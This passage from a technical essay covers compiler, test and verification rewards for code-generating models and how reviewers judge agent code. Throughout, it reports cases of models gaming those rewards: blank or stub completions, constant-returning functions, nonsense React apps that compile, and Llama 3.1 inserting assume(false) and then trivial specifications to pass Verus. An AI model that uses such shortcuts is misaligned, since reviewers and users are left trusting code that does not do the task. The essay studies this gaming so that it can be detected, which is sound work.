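$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

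Here $R_k$ is the reward of program $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every token in a program if the program's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a model writes four bodies for `max`, and the reward is +1 if the code compiles and −1 if it doesn't. If three of the four compile, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87.

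| Body | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| `if a > b { a } else { b }` | +1 | +0.58 |
| `a` | +1 | +0.58 |
| `todo!()` | +1 | +0.58 |
| `"seven"` | −1 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces the stub as strongly as the correct comparison. If the model later writes only programs that compile, every reward in the group is the same and every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no training signal, however many of the programs are wrong.

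A compile reward also favours short programs, because they have fewer places to make a mistake. If each line has a 1% chance of containing a compile error, a 100-line program compiles 37% of the time and a one-line program 99% of the time. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing each line more carefully or by writing fewer lines.

### CompCoder and blank completions

An early experiment, CompCoder, ran into this problem immediately. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) removed the last 25 tokens from each of 50,000 Python functions and trained a small model called CodeGPT to complete them. The reward was +1 if the whole function compiled and −1 if it didn't. The training used PPO, an older method than GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of a group average.

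If the part of the function that remains already compiles, adding nothing but spaces gives a program that compiles too. Wang and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes. They set a minimum length for completions, counted blank ones as failures, and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r' = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t \mid s)}{\rho(t \mid s)}$$

The model in training assigns the completion $t$ of the code $s$ the probability $\pi(t \mid s)$, and the original model assigns it $\rho(t \mid s)$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original model's.

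Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the original model left a completion blank once in a thousand times. A model that always leaves it blank incurs a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 1000 \approx 0.69$, which reduces its reward from 1 to 0.31. If half of the original model's completions compiled, then for a model that writes only those, each twice as often as before, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 2 \approx 0.07$, which reduces its reward from 1 to 0.93.

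The second model is close to the best possible one under the penalised reward. It writes what the original model would write if we discarded every program that failed to compile and sampled again. Correct programs and wrong programs that compile both become twice as common, so the ratio between them stays the same. At best, this kind of training multiplies the share of correct programs by $1/P(\text{compiles})$, the same factor by which a successful compile raises an evaluator's confidence that a program is correct.

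CompCoder raised the compile rate from 46.84% to 94.48%. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 76.48%. The rest of the gain came from a small added network that predicted whether code would compile, which Wang and colleagues used in training and then to choose among five candidate completions.

The results give little evidence about correctness. Wang and colleagues used `codeop`, a Python module that checks syntax, to check whether code compiled. `codeop` accepts `1 + "seven"`, or a call to a function that doesn't exist, so "compiles" means much less here than it does in Rust. They ran no tests and acknowledge that a high compile rate doesn't guarantee correct code.

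They did measure how closely the code resembled the original function, by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The score barely changed, from 64.47 to 64.53 out of 100. This suggests the model hadn't started writing something completely different, but textual similarity is a poor substitute for a test. The correct body of `max` is 25 characters long, and changing its `>` to `<` makes the function return the smaller number while leaving the text 96% similar. The body `a.max(b)` is also correct, but its text is very different from the original.

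Shojaee, Jain and colleagues later trained the model CodeT5 on the same kind of task in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their system, PPOCoder, used a reward that combined whether the code compiled with measures of its similarity to the reference code. The compile rate rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, but the share of completions identical to the original rose only from 42.61% to 42.63%.

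Training raised the compile rate by 45 percentage points but produced almost no additional matches with the original code. If it had simply replaced failures with fresh attempts, some of the new completions should have matched, though perhaps not many, since the failures were probably on harder functions. Some of the completions that now compile may be correct without matching the original, but we can't tell how many from the compile rate.

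### Partial credit

When tests are available, the reward can distinguish between kinds of failure. PPOCoder uses four values:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| All tests pass | +1 |
| A test fails | −0.3 |
| Run-time error | −0.6 |
| Compile error | −1 |

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, use the same values, which they credit to PPOCoder and an earlier system called CodeRL.

The middle values are meant to give a weak model something to learn from. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, and only a full pass earns a reward. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that none passes is 99%. All the rewards are then equal, and the model learns nothing from the group. With partial credit, a program that compiles scores higher than one that doesn't, so the model can learn to write valid code before it first solves the problem.

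Partial credit also puts a price on trying. Consider a model whose attempts at some task pass 10% of the time, fail a test 30% of the time and don't compile 60% of the time. Its average reward is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-0.3) + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.59.$$

A function that ignores its input and returns a constant always compiles but fails its tests, so it earns −0.3. The model would score higher by writing such a function than by attempting a real solution that doesn't compile.

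More generally, let $p$ be the share of attempts that pass and $c$ the share that don't compile, and leave run-time errors aside. The other $1 - p - c$ compile but fail a test. Trying earns more than giving up if

$$p - 0.3(1 - p - c) - c > -0.3,$$

which simplifies to $1.3p > 0.7c$, or roughly $p > 0.54c$. A model that fails to compile 60% of the time would have to pass 32% of the time before trying was worthwhile. If a share $e$ of attempts ends in a run-time error, the condition becomes $1.3p > 0.7c + 0.3e$, which is harder still to meet.

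Some ways of giving up earn a higher reward than others. The stub `todo!()` panics when a test calls it, and this run-time error earns −0.6, slightly less than the attempt in the example. A constant of the right type scores 0.7 above a compile error, compared with 0.4 for the stub, and is harder for a reviewer to spot. The same ordering applies inside real programs. When an age is missing, `unwrap` scores −0.6 and `unwrap_or(0)` scores −0.3, although a careful programmer might well prefer the panic.

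This incentive depends on the spacing of the rewards. Rescaling them linearly so that a compile error earns 0 and a full pass earns 1 puts a failed test at 0.35, without changing which strategy is better. Lowering that value to 0.05 makes trying the better strategy whenever $p > 0.053c$, which holds for the model in the example. In groups where nothing passes, the model can still learn from the differences between failures. At the opposite extreme, a reward for compiling alone gives the constant function the highest possible score, +1, while the model's honest attempts average −0.2.

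Rust makes the problem worse than Python does, because more attempts fail to compile. In *CRUST-Bench*, most of OpenAI o3's first attempts didn't build. On the four-value scale, they would average about −0.51 even if no project panicked, so a project full of constants would score higher. After three rounds of repair with compiler errors, the average would rise to about −0.12, which is better than the constants would score. A developer training a model to write Rust could weaken the incentive to submit constants by letting the model fix its compile errors before the program is scored.

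### Learning despite the incentive

The calculation compares two fixed strategies, but a model in training changes gradually. It can't learn to return constants unless it sometimes writes them, and the penalty for drifting discourages a sudden change of style. As the model learns to avoid compile errors, trying to solve the task also earns more reward. If the compile failures in the example fell from 60% to 10% and the other outcomes kept their relative proportions, the average reward would rise from −0.59 to −0.08.

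StepCoder shows that models can learn real skills under this reward. Dou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, on Python programming problems with tests. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 29.2% to 31.7% with ordinary PPO and to 36.1% with StepCoder. On the hardest problems, where the model should be most likely to give up, the share rose from 3.6% to 5.0% with PPO and to 8.6% with StepCoder. The figures for the hardest problems are rough because they represent only about 5, 7 and 12 problems out of 140.

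Two additions account for StepCoder's advantage over ordinary PPO. One is to begin training by giving the model most of a correct solution and asking it to write the rest, then move the starting point back towards the beginning as the model improves. This directly raises the pass rate early in training, which is a safer way to get past the threshold than increasing the reward for code that compiles. Without this addition, the model solved 34.6% of the problems.

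StepCoder's other addition is to leave code that the tests don't execute out of the training update. In one example, a test input ran only 75% of a solution, so the result didn't show whether the rest was correct. Ordinary training would still use that result to make every token more or less likely. Leaving out the unexecuted tokens keeps a passing test from reinforcing a branch that may be wrong. Without this change, the model solved 35.5% of the problems.

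Dou and colleagues also found that StepCoder reduced compile errors, most clearly on the harder problems, but run-time errors and wrong answers were still more common than compile errors in every model they examined. Python's compiler checks little, so there were fewer compile errors to remove than there would be in Rust.

### Apps that render a blank page

The clearest example of a model exploiting a compile reward comes from Yang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write small web apps with React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. Given a request for an app such as a dashboard or a form, the model had to write the whole app in a single file.

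An app counted as compiling if the tool Babel could convert its React code into plain JavaScript and a browser could render it without an error. The full reward combined this result with linter warnings and the scores of two AI judges, one reading the code and the other looking at a screenshot. Yang and colleagues then trained a version using only the compiler and the linter.

In that version, the compile rate rose to about 74%, but the apps stopped getting better. The model had learned to write the opening of a plausible app and fill the rest with nonsense. One example, an app for planning crop rotation, starts with a heading and two labelled input boxes. Two of its text strings are never closed, and after a button the code becomes repeated, meaningless words. The app passed the checks but rendered a blank page.

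The linter did not prevent this and may have made it worse. It subtracts points for each error or warning and adds none for useful features, so the surest way to get a perfect score is to write very little code.

Yang and colleagues report that adding a judge that reads the code removed this behaviour. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each app a score from 0 to 10 based on whether the code was valid, whether it accomplished the task and how the app was likely to look. With the full reward, three of the training methods they compared also ended with higher compile rates, between 88% and 94%, compared with 74% when compiling was almost all that counted.

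The experiment used one small model and ran each version once, so chance may have affected the size of the difference. No one tested whether the buttons worked. A second Claude model compared screenshots of the finished apps, which can reveal a blank page but not a calculator that adds when it should subtract.

The exact trick also depends on a lenient tool. Rust's compiler would reject the unfinished strings and stray words before type checking. A model trained on Rust would need a different shortcut, but `todo!()`, `loop {}` and a constant of the right type are all valid and shorter than this one. The experiment shows that a small model can find such a shortcut by itself, so it is reasonable to expect the same in Rust if the reward measures only whether the code compiles.

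### What the compiler contributes

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to include a compiler in the reward. It takes little compute compared with a judge, which requires another call to a large model for every program. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run that used 16 machines with 128 graphics processors for the model, and only two more machines to compile and test its code in eight languages. Those languages did not include Rust, and a large Rust project can take minutes to build, but `cargo check` skips the slowest stages.

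A compiler also gives the same code the same verdict every time, as long as the compiler and its settings stay the same. A test for a race condition may pass or fail by chance, and an AI judge may give the same code different verdicts. Yang and colleagues found that a noisy judge can disrupt training. When they used one to attribute faults in a screenshot to particular lines of code, this signal at full strength made the compile rate fall by 23.6 percentage points from its peak. The fall was only 2 points when they had the judge score the screenshot before giving it any code.

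Compiler errors include line numbers, which ordinary test failures may not. BoT-GRPO uses these line numbers to decide how much to penalize each token. Tokens on a faulty line receive the full penalty, tokens one, two and three lines away receive 75%, 50% and 25% of it, and the rest receive none. The partial penalties allow for errors caused by a nearby line, such as a borrow that conflicts with a `push` on the next line. With these penalties and similar ones from the linter and the judge, the model reached an 80% compile rate up to 1.9 times faster than with GRPO.

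Yang and colleagues recommend keeping such local penalties small compared with the reward for the whole program. Otherwise a failing program with few faulty lines could score better than one that succeeds.

Finally, a compiler can provide a reward where there are no tests, and PPOCoder's translation experiment suggests that this can improve correctness. Shojaee and colleagues trained CodeT5 to translate between programming languages using pairs of equivalent programs that had no tests. The reward included +1 if the translation compiled and −1 if it didn't, plus credit for sharing parts of the reference translation's syntax tree and for having values flow between the same variables. They then evaluated the model on functions from a separate collection that had tests, after removing those that overlapped with the training data.

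| Outcome, all language pairs | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| Compile error | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| Run-time error | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Failed a test | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Ran out of time | 4.1% | 5.6% |

The share of translations with compile errors fell by about 30 percentage points and the share that were correct rose by 24, so most of the gain in compiling code was also a gain in correct code. Among translations that compiled, the share that passed their tests rose from 56% before training to 65% after. That share would not have changed if the compile reward had only filtered out translations that failed to compile.

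The result varied by language. For translations from Python to C++, compile errors fell from 59.9% to 33.5%, but the share of correct translations rose by only about half as much. The share that compiled but failed a test rose from 11.1% to 23.2%.

The compiler signal probably accounts for only part of the improvement. In translations from Java to Python, reinforcement learning with the two similarity measures and no compiler signal raised the compile rate from 60.6% to 87.9%, and adding the compiler signal raised it to 92.1%. The similarity measures also give the model information about what the program should do, but developers can't use them without correct reference programs to compare its output with.

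Another comparison by Shojaee and colleagues shows how relying on a compile rate can lead to the wrong choice. They used the four-value reward to train several versions of CodeT5 on Python problems with tests, then evaluated them on a different set of problems.

| Reward | Compile rate | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Compiler and tests | 71.2% | 16.4% |
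| The same, plus matching data flow | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| The same, plus matching syntax | 90.2% | 18.3% |
| All of these together | 96.5% | 26.1% |

Compile rates and correctness generally rise together, but of the third and fourth versions, the one that compiles more often solves fewer problems. Matching data flow reflects more of what the code computes, while matching syntax mainly helps it compile.

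### Paying for progress between edits

The rewards described so far are given once the program is finished. An AI agent working on a large project may make dozens of edits before then, and the compiler can check the code after each one. If the agent earned one point for every error it fixed, it could earn points forever by repeatedly breaking and repairing the code.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state of the project a value $\Phi$, called its potential, and an edit that moves the project from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns

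$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential be minus the number of compile errors. If the number of errors goes from 3 to 5, then to 2 and then to 0, the rewards are −2, +3 and +2, which add up to 3. Going straight from 3 errors to 0 also gives a reward of 3. The intermediate potentials cancel, so breaking and repairing the code adds nothing to the total reward.

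Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this form in 1999 and proved that adding it to a task's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The agent only learns sooner whether it is heading in a good direction. If the task ends, the proof requires the potential to return to zero at that point. Suppose two agents start with 3 errors. One replaces the difficult function with a stub and has no errors left, while the other makes a serious attempt and has one left. Their edits have earned 3 and 2 points respectively, so without the reset the stub would score higher. Resetting the potential to zero adds nothing to the first agent's score and one point to the second's, so both finish with 3.

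Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, designed a reward of this kind for coding agents. A language server is a program that supplies an editor with errors, definitions and types while somebody writes code. Zhang's potential combines three of the things that such tools can report:

$$\Phi = -w_D D + w_S S + w_A A.$$

$D$ is the number of errors and warnings, $S$ measures whether a planned edit has passed its safety checks, and $A$ is the tool's confidence that it has found the piece of code the agent meant. The weights $w_D$, $w_S$ and $w_A$ set their importance and are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in Zhang's example. One step in the example removes three errors, raises $S$ by 1 and raises $A$ by 0.24, so its reward is $1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924$.

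Zhang intends this reward to supplement a reward for the task. The proofs show that the same code and tools always produce the same record, and that with $\gamma = 1$ a step never receives a negative reward if every component stays the same or improves and no tool fails. They do not establish how much the reward improves an agent's code.

The first of two departures from pure shaping is a separate penalty each time a tool reports a failure, such as an ambiguous reference. The penalty isn't a difference of potentials, and Zhang notes that it may change which behaviour is best. For instance, an agent might avoid a risky but necessary operation.

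The second concerns the part of the project being checked. An agent could appear to remove errors by switching the check from the whole project to one clean file, so Zhang's reward ignores the change in $D$ whenever the check moves to a different part. But an agent could then break one file while the tool is checking another, return to the broken file without a penalty, and earn points for repairing it. Checking the same part throughout, which Zhang's design allows, closes this loophole.

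Once those gaps are closed, shaping leaves the task reward to determine which program scores highest. That reward usually comes from tests, which models can also exploit, for instance by writing a `max` function that always returns 7 because its tests expect 7.

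## Formal verification: putting more of the specification within the compiler's reach

A type applies to every input, including those a test suite can't cover. If the return type of `max` required the result to be the larger of its two inputs, a body that always returns 7 would not compile. Programmers can express such requirements in several ways, from simple wrappers around numbers to complete specifications with machine-checked proofs.

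### Counting the functions of a type

There are $2 \times 2 = 4$ functions from `bool` to `bool` that always return, because each of the two inputs can give either of two outputs. One returns its input, one returns the opposite, and the other two return a constant. Choosing one of the four takes two bits of information, and the type leaves both open. For `max`, the same calculation gives $\log_2 (2^{32})^{2^{64}} = 2^{69}$ open bits. The three conditions in the specification of `max` determine all of them.

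Surprisingly, a more general type can leave fewer possibilities:

```rust
fn f<T>(x: T) -> T
```

The caller may choose any type for `T`, so the body cannot make a new value of that type. If `f` always returns and has no side effects, it can only return its argument.

John Reynolds stated the general principle, parametricity, in 1983. For any two types and any relation $R$ between their values, if $R$ holds between $x$ and $y$, it also holds between $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. The result for `f` follows from the case where both types are the same and $R$ holds only between one value $x$ and itself. $R$ must then also hold between $f(x)$ and $f(x)$, so $f(x) = x$.

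Philip Wadler's "Theorems for free!" (1989) derives theorems about functions from their types alone. Suppose `r` turns a list of any type into a list of the same type, and `g` is any function on the items. Applying `g` to every item and then `r` to the list gives the same result as applying `r` first and then `g` to every item. So `r` can reverse a list or drop every second item, but it can't sort. Sorting [1, 2] and then negating each number gives [−1, −2], while negating first and then sorting gives [−2, −1].

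Rust departs from this theory in several ways. The function `f` can panic, loop forever or print something. It can also look up how many bytes a `T` occupies and panic only for certain sizes. If the signature requires `T: 'static`, which excludes types containing short-lived references, safe code can even test whether `T` is `i32`:

```rust
fn f<T: 'static>(mut x: T) -> T {
    if let Some(n) = (&mut x as &mut dyn Any).downcast_mut::<i32>() {
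        *n = 0;
    }
    x
}
```

This function turns every `i32` into 0 and returns values of all other types unchanged.

For lists, though, ownership adds a guarantee that Wadler's theorem lacks. Unless the signature requires `T` to be copyable, safe code can't put the same item into the resulting `Vec<T>` twice.

### From wrappers to proofs

A newtype is a wrapper that makes the compiler treat an existing type as a separate one:

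```rust
struct Account(u64);
struct Cents(u64);

fn transfer(from: Account, to: Account, amount: Cents) { /* ... */ }
```

If all three arguments were plain `u64` numbers, all six orderings would compile. With the newtypes, only two do. The remaining mistake, swapping `from` and `to`, sends the money the wrong way. Separate types for the two accounts would prevent that too, but the programmer could still put the wrong account in a wrapper.

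Types can also record which stage of a process a value has reached, a technique that Rust programmers call typestate:

```rust
struct Unpaid { item: String }
struct Paid { item: String }

impl Unpaid {
    fn pay(self) -> Paid { Paid { item: self.item } }
}
impl Paid {
    fn ship(self) { println!("shipping {}", self.item); }
}
```

An `Unpaid` order has no `ship` function, so shipping it is a compile error. Shipping a `Paid` order twice is also a compile error, because the first call moves the order. But the types ensure only that the program calls `pay` before `ship`, and the body of `pay` never charges the customer.

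A refinement type combines an ordinary type with a condition on its values. In Flux, a checker that adds refinement types to Rust, the return type of `max` can be

```
i32{v: v >= a && v >= b && (v == a || v == b)}
```

Flux passes the condition to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values to make a logical formula true. For the body that returns `a`, the solver finds inputs that break the condition, such as 3 and 7, so Flux rejects the body. This method works best for conditions on numbers and lengths, such as an index being in range.

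Verus and Creusot, two other verifiers for Rust, use contracts. A contract has a precondition, which states which inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which states what holds when it returns. In Verus, the contract for `max` needs no precondition:

```rust
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> (r: i32)
    ensures r >= a, r >= b, r == a || r == b
{ if a > b { a } else { b } }
```

The standard notation for such a claim is $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$. This means that if the input satisfies the precondition $P$ and the code $C$ finishes, the output satisfies the postcondition $Q$. The claim is trivially true of code that never finishes, so ruling out `loop {}` requires a separate proof that the function finishes. For code with ordinary loops, the programmer or an AI model usually must also supply invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after each pass.

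Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, and it has dependent types, which can mention values:

```lean
def maxInt (a b : Int) : { r : Int // r ≥ a ∧ r ≥ b ∧ (r = a ∨ r = b) } :=
  if h : a > b then ⟨a, by omega⟩ else ⟨b, by omega⟩
```

The function returns a number and a proof that the number meets the three conditions. The `omega` procedure finds simple proofs about whole numbers. Any function with this type returns the same number for the same inputs, though its code and proof may be written differently.

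Lean can treat a proof as a value because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a logical statement is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, so a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Checking the proof means checking the function's type. Rust programs couldn't serve as proofs in this way, because `loop {}` has every type and would prove every statement. Lean prevents this by requiring the programs it uses as proofs to finish.

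A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every finished proof. A Verus result depends on a much larger solver, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) points out that nobody can re-check the result outside Verus. Lean can also be used for Rust code through Aeneas, which translates safe Rust into Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a collection of 2,045 programs that exist in both languages. A proof about the Lean version applies to the Rust version only if the translation is faithful.

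### A specification for sorting

The obvious postcondition for a sorting function is that the output is in order, meaning $r_i \le r_j$ whenever $i < j$. An empty list satisfies this because it has no two items to compare, so a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass verification. Stronger postconditions exclude more wrong answers. The table shows which outputs satisfy each condition for the input [3, 1, 3].

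| Output | In order | Same length as the input | Same set of values | Permutation of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An output is a permutation of the input if every value occurs equally often in both. A list of numbers has only one sorted permutation. Customer records sorted by age can have several, because two customers who are both 30 can appear in either order. If a program relies on that order, the specification needs another condition.

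*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) includes a contract for removing duplicates from a sorted list. It requires the output to contain the same set of values as the input, in strictly increasing order. These conditions are enough because strictly increasing order rules out repeats.

A sorting function proved to meet its specification can still be wrong for its user. The specification might require ascending order when the user wanted descending. Its precondition might allow only lists that are already sorted, in which case a function that returns its input unchanged passes. The postcondition also doesn't limit running time, so a function that tries every ordering satisfies it, even though a list of 20 items has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings.

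AI models write contracts with the same kind of gap. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

### Escape hatches

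Verification languages also let programmers switch off part of the checking. Verus accepts this body:

```rust
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> (r: i32)
    ensures r >= a, r >= b, r == a || r == b
{
    assume(false);
    a
}
```

`assume` tells the verifier to take a statement as true without proof, so a false one lets any body pass, like the impossible assumption in the Kani example. An evaluator needs to search for three kinds of escape hatch:

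| Escape hatch | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Statement assumed without proof | `assume` | `axiom` |
| Placeholder for a missing proof | `admit` | `sorry` |
| Trusted body that the checker doesn't examine | `#[verifier::external_body]` | `@[implemented_by]` |

Each has legitimate uses. A programmer might assume one step while working on another, or trust the body of a function that calls the operating system. So an evaluator has to decide whether each assumption is reasonable, which can't be determined by searching for `assume`. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof depends on, including the one that `sorry` uses. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports success under its benchmark's rules separately from compliance with a strict list of allowed axioms, and also runs an independent checker.

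AI models use these escape hatches. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck had the model Llama 3.1 70B translate programs into Verus from Dafny, an older language with built-in contracts. Programs that passed became examples in the model's later prompts. When the researchers removed their filters in a trial on 100 programs, the model at first used `assume(false)` in only one. That program became an example, and soon the model was using it everywhere. After the researchers blocked `assume(false)`, the model turned to trivial specifications and to a setting that permits infinite loops.

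Their filters searched for known escape hatches and used a model to compare each translation with its source. They also used an "exploit model" to generate trivial programs, such as one that returns an empty array, and discarded any new specification that such a program satisfied. This check would catch the weak sorting contract even if no one had written a correct one.

### Success rates by language

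*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean writing code and a proof from a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Models usually had five attempts at a task and saw error messages between attempts. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares the languages more directly, because its tasks have matching specifications in all three.

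| Language | Vericoding benchmark, any of nine models | AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash | AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 40.3% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% |

The first column counts a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model for each language solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it requires proof that machine arithmetic doesn't overflow, and that models have been trained on Lean mostly through mathematics.

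These rates went out of date quickly. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports 62.3% in Lean on AlgoVeri's 77 tasks. Results improved even faster on the 189 Lean tasks in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI o3, the best general-purpose model at the time, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and a correct specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for verifying programs that use loops and mutable variables, raised the solve rate to 55%, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* later reported settling all 189. Both results include tasks where the system proved that the program doesn't meet its specification.

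AI agents can now write proofs that used to take experts a long time. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. It also proved all 217 lemmas about Rust's `Arc`, `Mutex`, `RwLock` and `RefCell`, types that RustBelt also covers. Iris is public, so the model may have seen some of the original proofs. This doesn't affect whether its proofs are valid, but it may be less successful on new software.

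In most of these tasks, the model received the statement to prove. Success rates are much lower when it starts from a description in ordinary language. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to write the specification, code and proof for 687 programming problems, with Rust as the final language, and succeeded in 7.8% of the attempts.

### How many verified programs have weak specifications

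Programs can pass verification nearly every time if their specifications require almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method that generates Dafny and translates it to Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The metric was mainly at fault, since the method's example prompt didn't include a postcondition either. Dafny had proved only that most of these programs were well formed and would finish.

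Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A wrong specification is the most likely cause, though a faulty test or a faulty translation to Rust would have the same effect.

Wang and colleagues evaluated 13,716 Verus programs that five models wrote for 762 tasks. Tests on specific inputs and outputs rejected the contracts of 23.6% of the programs Verus had accepted. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed these tests and two other checks, one for trivial contracts and one for equivalence with a reference contract. The true rate of faulty contracts is probably well below the remaining 57.7%, because the solver sometimes fails to prove that two equivalent contracts are equivalent. Models and methods with higher acceptance rates did not consistently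 produce better contracts.

The reference specifications also contain errors, including ones that people wrote or reviewed:

- Bursuc and colleagues took specifications from existing benchmarks, Python tasks and library documentation, and used AI models to translate many of them between languages. They inspected five random successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.
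- The developers of *VeriContest* (2026), a Verus benchmark, corrected 132 of its 1,006 specifications during validation, or 13.1%.
- *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 tasks, and flagged 80 reference entries. CLEVER's own developers accepted every finding.

Preconditions can be wrong too. Ye and colleagues give the example of removing the item at position `k` from an array, where `k` must be less than the array's size. A precondition of `k < size - 1` leaves out the last item, so a function verified against it may do anything when a caller tries to remove that item. In *AuXSpec* (2026), two experts reviewed 100 generated specifications that an automatic evaluation had accepted. They found ten errors, all in the part that defines valid inputs.

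### What a correct specification adds

The tasks so far are mostly single functions. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. Proving everything a change depends on would be impractical, so they proved only the changed code correct and summarised the functions it calls as axioms. They tested each axiom by running the real function on many inputs.

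They then gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions. The table shows the share of tasks on which its repair passed the project's hidden tests.

| What the model had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

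The ranges cover three verification tools. A specification shows which functions need changing, but this explains less than half of the gain, since knowing the location alone raised the rate by only about 3 points. The comparison still somewhat overstates the benefit of specifications, because the system that wrote them could see the correct repair and the hidden tests, neither of which is available to a developer writing a specification before the bug is fixed.

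Specifications that the model wrote for itself didn't help. When the researchers had it write specifications as a separate task, a panel of AI auditors accepted only 56% of them. The usual fault was that a specification correctly described some of the functions involved in the issue but left others unconstrained, so a program could satisfy it without fixing the bug.

The same experiment shows why tests aren't a complete substitute. An AI auditor looked for inputs on which the unaided model's repairs behaved differently from the official ones, and found them for 134 of the 425 repairs (32%) that had passed every hidden test. Some of these differences may concern behaviour that the issue never specified, so the share of wrong repairs could be lower.

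### Specifications compared with tests

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing specifications as the main constraint on using formal verification. This effort matters more now that AI models write many of the proofs. Proofs in VeriContest add as many as 1,777 lines to a program. If the checker is reliable, nobody has to read them, but somebody still has to read the specification.

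That is a good exchange when the specification is much simpler than the code. One task from Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The code has to carry digits and handle lists of different lengths, but the main condition is a single line requiring the result's value to equal the sum of the two input values. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38.

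A test is easier to review than a specification. Anyone can see that sorting [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3], while noticing that a postcondition fails to account for repeated values takes practice. Two expert reviewers of VeriContest independently judged 152 postconditions and initially disagreed on 21 of them. A mistake in a specification can also have wider effects than a wrong expected value, which affects only one test. For example, a precondition that is never true makes the whole proof worthless.

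Tests can catch many of these mistakes with little effort. VeriContest's developers converted 854 postconditions into runnable checks and tried them on right and wrong outputs, which exposed 60 that were too weak. The empty list would expose the weak sorting contract in the same way. Ma and colleagues also planted bugs in each correct program and confirmed that verification then failed. This applies mutation analysis to the specification instead of the tests.

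Some code changes don't affect anything a contract can describe. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger tasks, it failed on 22 of them with every verification tool. Most of those 22 changes only renamed or moved code, and the rest altered things such as internal data structures, which a condition on inputs and outputs can't express.

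## Agents at work: deciding whether to accept their code

Most changes that AI agents make to software come without a formal specification. A reviewer typically gets a short description, a diff (the list of added and removed lines) and a green build (one that finished without errors). A green build gives a Rust change the same guarantees as any other Rust code that compiles, but it is very weak evidence that the agent did the task.

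### Why the final build is weak evidence

An agent compiles its own code, fixes the errors and builds again until none remain, then hands the change over. Almost every change a reviewer receives therefore compiles, whether or not it is correct.

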